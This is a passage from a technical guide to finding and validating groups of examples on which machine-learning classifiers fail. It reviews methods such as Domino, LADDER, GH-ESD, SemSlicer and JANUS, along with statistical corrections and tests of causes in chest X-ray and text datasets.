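In a neighbour search, the analyst marks which examples have the fault, but the search uses these marks only to choose new seeds. Active slice discovery, Zhang and colleagues' approach, uses them to train a small model that predicts whether an example belongs to the slice. The program picks an example, a person confirms or rejects it, and the program retrains the model. This repeats until the person has judged an agreed number of examples. Rejections are useful here because they help the model learn where the slice ends.

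Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on a public collection of online comments for toxicity classification, using existing labels in place of the person. Some slices contained comments about a group, such as women or Christians, and others contained comments that had drawn a certain reaction, such as "disagree" or "sad". The comments' representations came from Llama-3.1-8B, either directly from its second-to-last layer or through a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

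The program can use several rules to choose which comments to ask about. Uncertainty rules pick the comment whose predicted probability of belonging to the slice is closest to 0.5. If three comments have probabilities of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.10, these rules pick the one with 0.55. The researchers tried three versions (least confidence, prediction entropy and breaking ties), which rank comments identically when the only answers are yes and no. Diversity rules choose comments that cover the data broadly, for example by clustering the representations. On the "disagree" slice, the uncertainty rules reached higher accuracy with fewer labels than the diversity rules or random choice.

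The table shows the best results for that slice.

| Representation | Slice model | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama layer | small neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
| Llama layer | linear model | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse autoencoder | small neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse autoencoder | linear model | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result used 2% of the available labels, but it took careful tuning, which in practice also requires labels to check how well each setting works. The linear model needed little tuning and did better with the sparse autoencoder. It learned the slices about women and Christians from a few hundred labels, but with fewer than 1,000 it showed hardly any improvement on the "disagree" and "sad" slices. Comments about Christians tend to contain the same words, while people can disagree with a comment for many reasons.

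Accuracy is a weak measure for this task because most comments may lie outside the slice. If only 20% of comments belonged to it, a model that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate but find no members. The researchers do not give the size of the "disagree" slice, so how much 85.8% improves on always answering "no" is hard to judge. Precision and recall for the slice would show how well the model finds its members.

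An analyst with a single seed cannot start with uncertainty rules, because the slice model first needs both confirmed and rejected examples. A few rounds of neighbour search will supply them. After that, the nearest neighbours are best for finding more examples of the fault quickly, since most of them will probably have it. Uncertain examples are more useful for finding where the group ends.

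## Describing a group and checking that the description fits

Before a developer can act on a slice, someone has to work out what its examples have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, imagine a company that tests a detector for self-driving cars to find out where it misses stop signs. If the company concludes that the detector fails in snow, it can collect more data in snowy regions or delay the launch there. But if the detector actually works as well in snow as in other conditions, the company wastes this effort and may make the detector worse on other pictures.

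### Comparing two grids

Analysts usually describe a slice by displaying its images in a grid and looking for a shared property. A single grid can mislead, because the most obvious property may be common to the whole class. Snow in 16 of 20 missed photos of skis does not explain the misses if 16 of 20 random photos of skis also contain snow. The analyst therefore needs a contrast set, a second grid of random examples from the same class, to find properties that are common in the slice and rare in the contrast set.

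Some property will often stand out by chance. Suppose an analyst has 30 unrelated properties in mind, and each occurs in 20% of the class. In a grid of 20 random images, any one property has a 3% chance of appearing in eight or more, but the chance that at least one of the 30 does is 62%. The analyst should therefore write down the description and then count how often it fits members of the slice that were not in the grid.

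A useful description names one property and is clear enough for someone else to apply to a new image. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues reject "small tennis rackets" as ambiguous and suggest "tennis rackets designed for children".

### Descriptions from a machine

Domino describes a slice with the text nearest to it in CLIP's shared space for images and text, as Stanford AI Lab explains. That text may just be the name of the class, and subtracting the centre of the class from the centre of the slice avoids this. Suppose all cars are centred at (5, 1) and a slice of car interiors is centred at (5, 4), with the word "car" at (1, 0) and "dashboard" at (0, 1). If similarity is the dot product, "car" scores 5 for the slice and "dashboard" scores 4. Subtracting the class centre moves the slice to (0, 3), so "car" scores 0 and "dashboard" scores 3.

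In tests with known failures, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Domino produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of settings. This test is strict because a good paraphrase does not count.

#### Sentences about what the errors lack

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, compare the images that a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong. Their method, LADDER, translates the classifier's own representations into a space shared with text. For each class it then computes

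Δ = average representation of the correct images − average representation of the misclassified images,

and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences with the largest dot product with Δ. These sentences describe what the correct images tend to have and the misclassified ones tend to lack. They come from automatic captions for photographs and from radiology reports for X-rays. The reports need not belong to the same images, and for the pneumothorax classifier they came from a different collection.

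For pneumothorax, several of the top sentences mentioned chest tubes (the drains described earlier), and for landbirds they mentioned bamboo forests. The language model GPT-4o then used the sentences, but no images, to propose properties that the classifier might depend on, and wrote a few test sentences for each property. LADDER averages the representations of a property's test sentences and scores every image by its similarity to that average. Images with a low score count as lacking the property, and they form an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above that of the class.

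The classifier was 97.3% accurate on waterbirds that LADDER scored as flying and 68.6% accurate on the others. For pneumothorax, accuracy was about 98% on images that LADDER scored as showing chest tubes and 31% on the others. The 31% probably exaggerates the problem, because LADDER scores an image from the classifier's own representation. A low score may partly reflect that the classifier did not recognise the pneumothorax, whether or not the image shows a tube. In the researchers' comparison of repair methods, the ordinary classifier was 60.3% accurate on pneumothorax patients without tubes.

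This problem does not arise when the groups come from written records. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model the patient data and scanner settings stored with mammograms. It suggested age as a factor, and accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients whose recorded age was 70 or over and the rest.

#### Hypotheses checked in the images

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order, starting with descriptions and then looking for matching errors. The method is for object detection, where a model may miss only one of several objects in a photo. Given a short description of the task, a language model lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". To find difficulties specific to the dataset, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, describes individual regions of sample images. The language model then turns recurring details, such as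 what tends to hide an object, into further hypotheses.

Next, the vision-language model looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis is true of it. GH-ESD uses the model's raw scores for the words "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, to compute a matching score:

c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

With raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", c is 0.88. If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects with c above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning that the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in c.

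This procedure accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few cars hidden by trees to judge that description. The rule is easy to satisfy when a window contains few objects, and Zhang and colleagues mention five as a possible minimum. For example, if five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 10. In the researchers' tests, a stricter version that requires a statistically significant correlation worked about as well.

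#### The limits of the vocabulary

An automatic method can only describe a failure that its language covers. Domino chooses from a set of candidate phrases, so it cannot name a property that none of them mentions. LADDER depends on what people or captioning programs write down. Radiologists, for example, record chest tubes but have little reason to record a faint trace left by the scanner. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced radiologists' reports with text from two models trained to describe chest X-rays, LADDER's results got worse. GH-ESD can test any hypothesis that can be written as a sentence, provided the vision-language model can recognise the property in an image.

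Familiar test cases may make these methods look better than they are. Researchers had written about waterbirds on water and about pneumothorax and chest tubes for years before LADDER appeared, so both were probably in GPT-4o's training data. The model may be less likely to suggest an artefact that nobody has described.

### How often people's descriptions are true

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at slices reach correct conclusions about the model. Their 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The researchers trained a standard image network on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of random errors as a baseline, for a total of 60 image sets.

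Each participant saw 12 of these sets, four from each source, without knowing which source they came from. Three participants saw each set. For each set, they first looked at 40 random images of the object, and then at the top 20 images of a slice, where a red border marked those in which the model had missed the object. They then described one group on which they thought the model did badly, marked the images that fitted the description, and rated how hard it was to write. This produced 180 descriptions.

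To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank the images of that object by similarity to the text. They kept up to 40 fitting images from the top 80, following written criteria and without knowing which source had led to the description. They dropped descriptions with fewer than 15 fitting images, which left 136. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the fitting images was at least 20 points lower than on the 100 images most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".

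By this standard, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. The table also gives results for two other checks. One compares the images that fit the description with all images of the object. The other makes the same comparison but searches for images that match the description better than they match the object's name alone.

| Source of the images | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all images | Correct, with the other search | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
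|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% | – |

Domino came first every time, but in the main check only its advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The percentages depend heavily on the comparison. For example, the model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical photos but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. If it found the broccoli in 60% of the photos that fitted a description, the description would count as correct in the main check but incorrect in the comparison with all broccoli photos.

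People easily see patterns in random errors. Participants found a description that fitted almost nine of 20 images, even though the images were selected only for the object and the error. About a third of these descriptions were correct, perhaps because people can guess some of what makes an object hard to find. Domino's 73% is therefore better compared with 35% than with zero.

A description that fitted more of the slice was no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Participants also often disagreed, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the two algorithms' slices, including a slice showing broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

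Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at everyday photos, since radiologists know which differences matter. Several participants wanted to see more than 20 images, and one asked to search the dataset for other images to test a description. Such a search might have helped participants correct some of their mistakes.

### Finding every example that fits

A description can fit a slice perfectly and still be wrong about the classifier, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. Suppose a classifier has an overall accuracy of 90%, and the data contain 300 photos of skiers, of which it misclassifies 30. A slice made up of those 30 photos fits the description "skiers", but "fails on skiers" is false, because the classifier's accuracy on skiers is also 90%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why their participants' descriptions could be wrong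 even when they fit a slice well.

The slice may still contain a real failure that fits a narrower description. Suppose 40 of the 300 skiers are in fog, and 28 of the 30 errors are among them. The classifier is right on 12 of the 40 skiers in fog (30%) and on 258 of the other 260 (99%). Determining whether "skiers" or "skiers in fog" better describes the failure requires a search for every example that fits each description.

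*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which does this for text. The user enters a description, such as "Muslim", and the program turns it into the question "Is the text related to muslim?" A language model then answers yes or no for every text in the dataset. The question can include eight sample texts with answers from a stronger model, and a person can improve the wording.

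Keyword search takes less effort but misses too many relevant examples. A search for "muslim" or "islam" does not find comments that refer to Muslims by mentioning Saudi Arabia or Turkey. In a set of hotel reviews, a search for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. After studying 30% of those reviews, the researchers added phrases such as "far from" and "close to", and the search then found 65%.

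The table shows how well SemSlicer's groups matched the existing labels, measured by the F1 score. The automatic version in the table uses sample texts labelled by the stronger model.

| Dataset | Question only | Automatic, with sample texts | Sample texts and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, test comments about seven social groups | 83.4% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| AdaTest, hotel reviews | 64.1% | 78.7% | 85.3% |
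| Amazon, product reviews | 63.4% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| CivilComments, online comments | 44.2% | 56.8% | 59.2% |
| Average over 26 groups | 63.0% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| Estimated cost per group for 6,000 comments | $0.26 | $1.69 | $9.56 |

Yang and colleagues estimate that crowd workers would charge $432 to label the same 6,000 comments. SemSlicer needs about 15 minutes with sample texts. Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones would probably label more accurately.

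The results for CivilComments are poor partly because the groups are so small. For example, 150 of the 6,000 comments (2.5%) are about men. If a model found all of them but also wrongly included 5% of the rest, or 293 comments, only about a third of its group would be about men. But some of the apparent mistakes were errors in the existing labels. Yang and colleagues read 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in four groups, contrary to the existing labels, and judged that 24 of them belonged.

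Imperfect groups can still reveal a failure. Suppose a classifier is 70% accurate on a group and 90% accurate on everything else. If half of the collected texts do not belong to the group, accuracy on the collection is 80%, which is still 10 points lower than on everything else. In the tests, the classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 groups, and SemSlicer's automatic version identified all seven.

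It also raised one false alarm, for comments about gay people in HateCheck. The classifier was 70.6% accurate on the true group but only 63.8% on SemSlicer's version. A collection that leaves out easy examples or adds difficult ones can thus make a classifier appear to fail on a group when it does not. Before acting on a result, a developer should read some of the texts that SemSlicer included and some that it left out.

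Reading the texts can also show that the description was wrong. A researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about unequal power between men and women, and agreed with most of the results after changing the description to "power imbalance".

SemSlicer handles only text, but GH-ESD's yes-or-no questions work in much the same way for images. With either, the developer can compare all examples that fit a description with all those that don't, instead of comparing the slice with the rest of the data.

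### A performance gap between men and women

A true description of a group may not explain why the classifier fails on it. Earlier work found that chest X-ray classifiers perform differently on male and female patients, even after training on equal numbers of both. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) uses slices to look for the reason.

They clustered the representations of a pneumothorax classifier, separately for patients with and without the disease. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer (1 or 0), and compared the best and worst. The share of patients with chest drains differed between these clusters, which suggested that the classifier was relying on drains, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. The classifier also gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with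 drains, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease.

In CheXpert, drains appeared in 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax and 14.7% of the women without it. Suppose a classifier raises a false alarm for 40% of these patients if they have a drain and 10% if they don't, regardless of sex. The false alarm rate is then 0.230 × 40% + 0.770 × 10% = 16.9% for men and 0.147 × 40% + 0.853 × 10% = 14.4% for women. The rates differ by sex only because drains are more common in the men.

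To test this explanation, Olesen and colleagues measured performance on two versions of the CheXpert test set. With the natural distribution of drains, the difference between men and women was significant. When drains were made equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant. This is much stronger evidence than the contents of the slices, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and checked whether the gap changed too. It does not prove that drains explain the whole gap, since a small difference can remain without reaching significance. The clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had.

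The researchers repeated the search for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. They looked through the best and worst slices and noticed heart monitor (ECG) cables. They then labelled 100 random images from each slice.

| Patients | Cables in the worst slice | Cables in the best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The pattern fits a classifier that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis, which leads to false alarms in patients with cables and missed cases in patients without them. Labelling only the extreme slices saved the researchers a great deal of work, but the table does not show the classifier's accuracy on all patients with cables. Measuring that would require finding every image with cables, as with the skiers. Olesen and colleagues suggest that cables may explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis, but they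 report no balanced test like the one for drains.

The researchers are not radiologists, but they were able to label the cables themselves because cables are easy to see once someone thinks to look for them. They warn that a classifier may also rely on features that people cannot see, which comparing grids would not reveal.

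## Testing whether a group really fails

A slice can have a clear description and a high measured error rate even if the model is no worse on that kind of data than on the rest. Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of misclassifying any image, and an analyst divides 2,000 test images into 50 clusters of 40. Each cluster will contain about four errors on average, but has about a 4% chance of containing eight or more. On average, about two of the 50 will therefore seem to fail at least twice as often as normal. The probability that the worst cluster has eight or more errors is 1 − 0.958⁵⁰, or about 88%.

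An ordinary confidence interval offers little protection. For eight errors in 40, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for proportions) runs from 10.5% to 34.8%, which just excludes the true rate of 10%. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 datasets with no real signal and picked the highest-scoring candidate in each. The usual 90% interval contained that candidate's true value in less than 1% of the datasets. With a strong signal, it did so in 89%, because the best candidate then almost always has the highest score.

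Error-aware clustering adds another bias because it groups examples partly by whether the classifier got them wrong. Suppose a cluster of 40 images contains four errors. If the method swaps five correctly classified images near the border for five misclassified ones from neighbouring clusters, the error rate rises from 10% to 22.5%, although the classifier is no worse there. Neufeld and colleagues found a similar effect with regression trees, which also group examples with similar outcomes. When the data had no real signal, the 90% interval for a group's average contained the true value only 36% of the time.

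### Measuring on new data

The first remedy is to set the grouping rule using one part of the data and measure the error rates on another. Each of the two bad-looking clusters then has only a 4% chance of showing eight or more errors among 40 new images, so the chance that either does is about 8%. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this works even if the analyst found the groups by informal browsing. The drawback is that the images used for the search cannot also be used to measure the final error rates.

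The rule also has to assign new images to groups without using the model's errors on them. Domino's full likelihood includes the label and the prediction, so using it to assign new images can gather the new errors into the same slice. Leaving out the label helps, but the predictions can still distort the result.

In a study of chest X-rays, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work with Domino by adding intervals and significance tests. They again formed the groups from representations and predictions, without the labels. The worst group had an accuracy of 61%, compared with 87% overall. In that group, the classifier detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the patients without one, so it must have flagged nearly everyone as having one.

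On the whole test set, the classifier found 47% of the enlarged hearts and correctly classified 94% of the other patients as negative. Given the overall accuracy, about 15% of the patients must have had enlarged hearts, and only about 58% of the positive predictions were right. The worst group is therefore about as accurate as any set of positive predictions, and it need not correspond to a particular kind of patient. It was also the only group whose AUC differed significantly from the rest, but AUC tends to fall when a group contains only high scores, because the easy comparisons with low scores are missing. The X-ray group, like the skin lesion group, may therefore have mainly collected one kind of prediction.

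Using new data does not make a standard test of whether two clusters differ in the features that defined them valid. K-means can split a single cloud of points with no cluster structure in half, and new points assigned to the two halves will also differ, because they are assigned using those same features. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that standard tests give far too many false positives in this situation. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) offers valid p-values for clusters of a network's features. A low p-value is evidence that the clusters are distinct, but the classifier may be equally accurate on both.

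### Intervals and minimum sizes

Every reported error rate needs a confidence interval and the size of the group. With 80 errors among 400 images, the 95% interval is 16.4% to 24.2%, less than a third as wide as the interval for 8 errors among 40 images. Unless a search is weighted towards larger groups, it tends to return the smallest ones allowed, because chance produces the most extreme error rates in small groups.

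Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, observed this drift in a search over recorded attributes such as age and sex. They split each dataset into four parts for training the classifier, searching, testing significance and final evaluation. The significance test compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. On a set of census records, a plain search with a minimum size of 20 returned five groups averaging 27 people. Their AUC was 0.92 below the overall value, close to the worst possible ranking, but none passed the test. A search that also favoured large, balanced groups returned groups of about 6,500 people with an AUC only 0.06 below the overall value, and 77 of its 100 best groups passed. On a dataset of 690 credit applications, the same search found 41 groups, none of which passed.

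Such a test can miss a real problem in a group. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and estimates how likely the audit is to detect a given difference. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot tell whether an audit found no difference because the classifier is fair or because the test set was too small.

### Correcting for the number of groups

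Someone who tests all 50 clusters needs stronger evidence for each one. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. A cluster of 40 then needs at least 12 errors to count as a finding. This stricter threshold removes most false alarms, but a cluster whose true error rate is 20%, twice the normal rate, would have that many errors only about 9% of the time.

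The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of making any. It sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L,

where q is the share of false findings that the analyst accepts. The r groups with the smallest p-values count as findings. With 50 clusters and q = 0.10, five clusters with p-values of 0.01 would all pass, since 0.10 × 5/50 = 0.01, but none would pass Bonferroni.

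Both corrections depend on accurate p-values, which approximate tests may not give for small groups. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated 1,000 observations in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. Two of the tests flagged far too many groups even after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. An exact test avoids this problem for counts of errors.

#### Slice Finder

With a fixed set of clusters, the analyst knows how many tests to correct for. A search that keeps trying new combinations of attributes has no such number in advance. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, designed Slice Finder for this case. It looks for groups with simple definitions, such as "married" or "male", and requires a significantly higher loss and a minimum effect size:

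φ = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside).

Significance alone is not enough, because with 30,000 records even a trivial difference can be significant. The effect size measures how large the difference is, and a value of 1 means that the average losses differ by about one standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A classifier that predicts income from census records had an average loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28.

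Slice Finder handles the unknown number of tests with alpha-investing. The search starts with an error budget, which each test draws on and each significant result adds to. Slice Finder tests groups with fewer conditions first and, among groups with the same number of conditions, larger groups first. It uses the whole budget on each test, assuming that real failures tend to appear early in this order. If they appear late, tests without significant results may already have used up the budget. Chung and colleagues also tried plain k-means on their data. The clusters had average effect sizes around zero, so grouping similar records was not enough to find groups where the model fails.

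### Repeating the search

The analyst should also repeat the search with other random seeds and numbers of clusters, because a slice that disappears when the cluster boundaries shift is a poor basis for collecting data or retraining. The overlap between two slices is the number of examples they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, if the first search finds a slice of 40 images and a repeat finds a slice of 45 that includes 30 of them, the overlap is 30/55, or about 55%.

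But a group can also reappear because of how the method works. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, two of their worst groups returned in similar form. In one, the classifier called almost everyone ill, and its accuracy was 61% both times. The other was associated with pacemakers and had accuracies of 76% and 73% in the two versions. The first group probably returned because both versions used the same predictions. Repeating a search on the same images also reuses the same errors, so it cannot replace a test on new images.

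### Decoys and the JANUS audits

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) present JANUS in *Measurement Under Selection*. The method estimates how large a gap chance alone would produce in a given dataset. They developed it for language models, but it needs only a record of which answers were wrong and a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long". For a slice found by clustering, the property could be whether an example matches the slice's written description. The analyst has to finalise the list before looking at the audit's errors, so any errors that inspired a description must come from examples outside the audit.

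JANUS divides the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set. In the discovery set, it takes the error rate of examples with a property and subtracts the error rate of those without it. It then makes decoys by shuffling the property's yes and no values among the examples. If 30 of 80 questions are long, a decoy marks 30 random questions as "long". The decoy group is the same size as the real one, but any difference in error rate between its examples and the rest is due to chance.

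To set the bar, JANUS looks for the smallest gap τ at which

(L / K) × D(τ) / R(τ) ≤ 0.10.

Here L is the number of real properties and K the number of decoys, while R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of each with a gap of at least τ in either direction. Suppose six of ten real properties and 12 of 200 decoys have a gap of at least 25 points. We would expect about 10 × 12/200 = 0.6 real properties to have a gap that large by chance. The ratio of 0.6 to six is 0.10, so 25 points is an acceptable threshold. A property that meets the threshold also needs a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction in the holdout set.

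Repantis and colleagues audited the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 three times. For the first audit, they wrote 160 questions about linked tables. Half of the questions required a longer chain of lookups, and the model got 65% of those wrong, compared with 7.5% of the rest. The other audits used samples from MuSiQue and LongBench v2, two public question-answering benchmarks. For comparison, they ran SliceLine, which searches combinations of properties for groups with many errors.

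| Audit | Overall error rate | Error rate in SliceLine's groups | Properties tested by JANUS | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 36% | 88–95% | 10 | 6 |
| MuSiQue | 44% | 55–57% | 7 | 0 |
| LongBench v2 | 51% | 85–93% | 41 | 0 |

Five of the six confirmed properties involve the longer chain, so they amount to one finding. The sixth is that the needed rows come late in the tables, and the error rate was lower when they did. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one passed a threshold based on the decoys. That property's gap shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

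SliceLine's groups on the two benchmarks may still be real, because the audits were too small to detect moderate differences. In simulations where a single property raised the error rate by 10 percentage points, JANUS confirmed it less than 4% of the time. JANUS reached about 80% only when the difference was 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit.

Exact tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.10 confirmed the same six properties as JANUS and also found nothing on the benchmarks. They gave fewer false alarms when the errors were shuffled so that no property mattered, confirming at least one property in 1.4% of the LongBench v2 runs, compared with 8.5% for JANUS. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 4%. For yes-or-no properties, exact tests with Benjamini–Hochberg therefore seem the better default.

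The researchers also repeated the split into discovery and holdout sets 200 times. The longer chain passed every time, but they confirmed nothing in 197 of the MuSiQue runs and 194 of the LongBench v2 runs.

### Finding out why the group fails

Confirming a gap does not show what caused it. The examples may be hard for everyone, their labels may be wrong, or the classifier may depend on an artefact. More than one of these causes can apply to the same group, and each has its own test.

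#### Difficulty

To test for difficulty, the analyst gives the same examples to people or to other models and compares how much accuracy drops in the group. If a classifier is 70% accurate in the group and 90% elsewhere, and radiologists reach 74% and 93%, the drops are nearly equal and the images are probably just hard. If the radiologists reach 92% and 93%, the images contain information that the classifier does not use. The labels should come from another source, such as a biopsy, because radiologists will look too accurate if they are scored against their own judgements. Other models should have different training data, since models trained on the same images can learn to rely on the same artefact.

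The direction of the beam in a chest X-ray can make a case harder for both people and classifiers. The heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front, so radiologists prefer to judge its size from images where the beam enters from the back. The classifier that Bissoto and colleagues studied detected 46% of the enlarged hearts in the front-entry images and 59% in the others. Bissoto and colleagues suggest taking another image in doubtful cases, which would supply the missing information.

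#### Wrong labels

Testing for wrong labels requires a random sample from the slice and another from the rest of the class. Reviewers should relabel both without seeing the original labels, the predictions or which sample an image came from. The samples need to include images that the classifier apparently got right, since relabelling only its apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it.

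In a two-class task, the classifier might disagree with 20 of the 50 labels sampled from the slice, an error rate of 40%. The reviewers find that 15 of those 20 labels are wrong, and so is one of the 30 labels the classifier agreed with. The classifier therefore made 5 + 1 = 6 real errors, or 12%. If the corrected error rate outside the slice is also about 12%, the slice's higher measured error rate came from wrong labels.

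#### Artefacts

To test a suspected artefact, the analyst intervenes by changing that feature and leaving everything else alone. The best test both removes the feature and adds it elsewhere, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the source tag out of a horse picture and pasted it onto a picture of a car. If the classifier relies on the feature, removing it should lower the score for the associated class and adding it should raise that score.

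Bissoto and colleagues noticed pacemakers in one of the groups where their classifier did worst, and suspected that it relied on them. They retrained it with extra weight on that group, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 test images with pacemakers. But the original classifier also had a balanced accuracy of 70% on the whole test set, so by this measure the pacemaker patients were not a failing group. The gain could also be chance, given only 200 images. The researchers say their analysis does not establish causes. Editing pacemakers out of some images and into others would test the suspicion more directly.

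#### When the edit changes too much

The edit itself can affect the prediction. A grey box over a watermark removes the watermark but adds a shape that the classifier may never have seen in training. The five replacements for the "aeroplane" padding lowered the score by different amounts, so part of the change depended on the replacement.

A sham edit helps separate the two effects. If covering the tag lowers the "horse" score from 0.90 to 0.50, and covering an equally large patch of background lowers it to 0.85, then about 0.35 of the drop is due to the tag. The background patch should be similar to the tag area in position and texture, because a box in the middle of the picture might cover the horse.

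Some edits also remove real evidence. A pacemaker sits near the heart in many X-rays, and a program that fills in the area behind it may redraw the heart's outline. Image generators can also change other features, such as making the patient look younger while removing the device. Someone who does not know the purpose of the test should check that the correct label still applies and try to tell edited images from untouched ones. If they can easily spot the edited images, the classifier may be able to as well.

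A prediction that does not change is also ambiguous, because a pasted tag may have the wrong size or contrast, and removing a cable may leave its shadow behind. If no edit is convincing, the analyst can compare real images with and without the feature after matching them for disease, age and scanner. Olesen and colleagues did something similar when they made drains equally common in men and women. Real images avoid editing faults, but the groups may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

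### Judging another team's findings

Someone who did not take part in the search can check the following:

- The team states how many groups, encoders and settings it tried, including those it dropped.
- The error rate comes from examples that played no part in finding or describing the group, and the rule that assigned them did not use their errors.
- The group's size and an interval accompany the error rate. If predictions helped to form the group, the comparison is with examples that received the same prediction.
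- The significance test covers every group that the team tested on the new data, including the ones that failed.
- A similar group appears with other seeds and numbers of clusters.
- The error rate applies to everything that fits the description, not just to the part of it that the slice happened to contain.
- Any claim about the cause rests on a comparison with people or other models, a blind relabelling, or an edit with a sham control.
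- If the team found nothing, it says how large a gap it could have detected.

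## How well the methods recover known failures

A search on real data can find genuine failures, but there is no way to know how many it missed. To count the misses, researchers plant a failure. They choose a subpopulation, train a classifier that does badly on it, run a slice discovery method without giving it the membership labels, and compare the returned slices with the true members. Most of the scores below come from two test beds, one that Eyuboglu and colleagues built to test Domino and another, SpotCheck, that Plumb and colleagues built to test PlaneSpot.

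### The two test beds

The Domino framework contains 1,235 trained classifiers, each with its dataset and a record of which examples belong to the planted slice. The natural images come from CelebA and ImageNet, and the medical data are chest X-rays and EEG recordings. Each failure has one of three causes, and the last three columns of the table give the number of classifiers for each cause.

| Cause | How the researchers plant it | Natural images | X-rays | EEG |
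|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | a subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class | 177 | 15 | 10 |
| Spurious correlation | the label correlates with another property, at a strength of 0.2 to 0.8 | 520 | 176 | 10 |
| Noisy labels | 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong | 287 | 30 | 10 |

If pneumothorax correlates with chest drains, for example, the planted slices are the patients with pneumothorax but no drain and the patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. The framework includes a classifier only if its accuracy in the slice is more than 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. The method searches for slices in the validation data, and the researchers score them on separate test data.

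Trained classifiers may have failures that nobody planted, so the framework also includes the simulated classifiers described earlier. On natural images, the simulated classifiers are right 40% of the time in the planted slice and 75% of the time elsewhere.

SpotCheck uses computer-drawn pictures of squares, rectangles, circles and text, and the classifier must tell whether each picture contains a square. Each planted failure, or blindspot, is a group of pictures that share a combination of five to seven features, such as a speckled background with a striped orange square and some text. Plumb and colleagues gave every training picture in a blindspot the wrong label. The classifiers were then right on about 99% of the pictures outside the blindspots and almost none inside them. Because the researchers control every feature, they can check that the classifier has no other failing groups. They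 tested the methods on 100 classifiers with one to three blindspots each.

### What the scores measure

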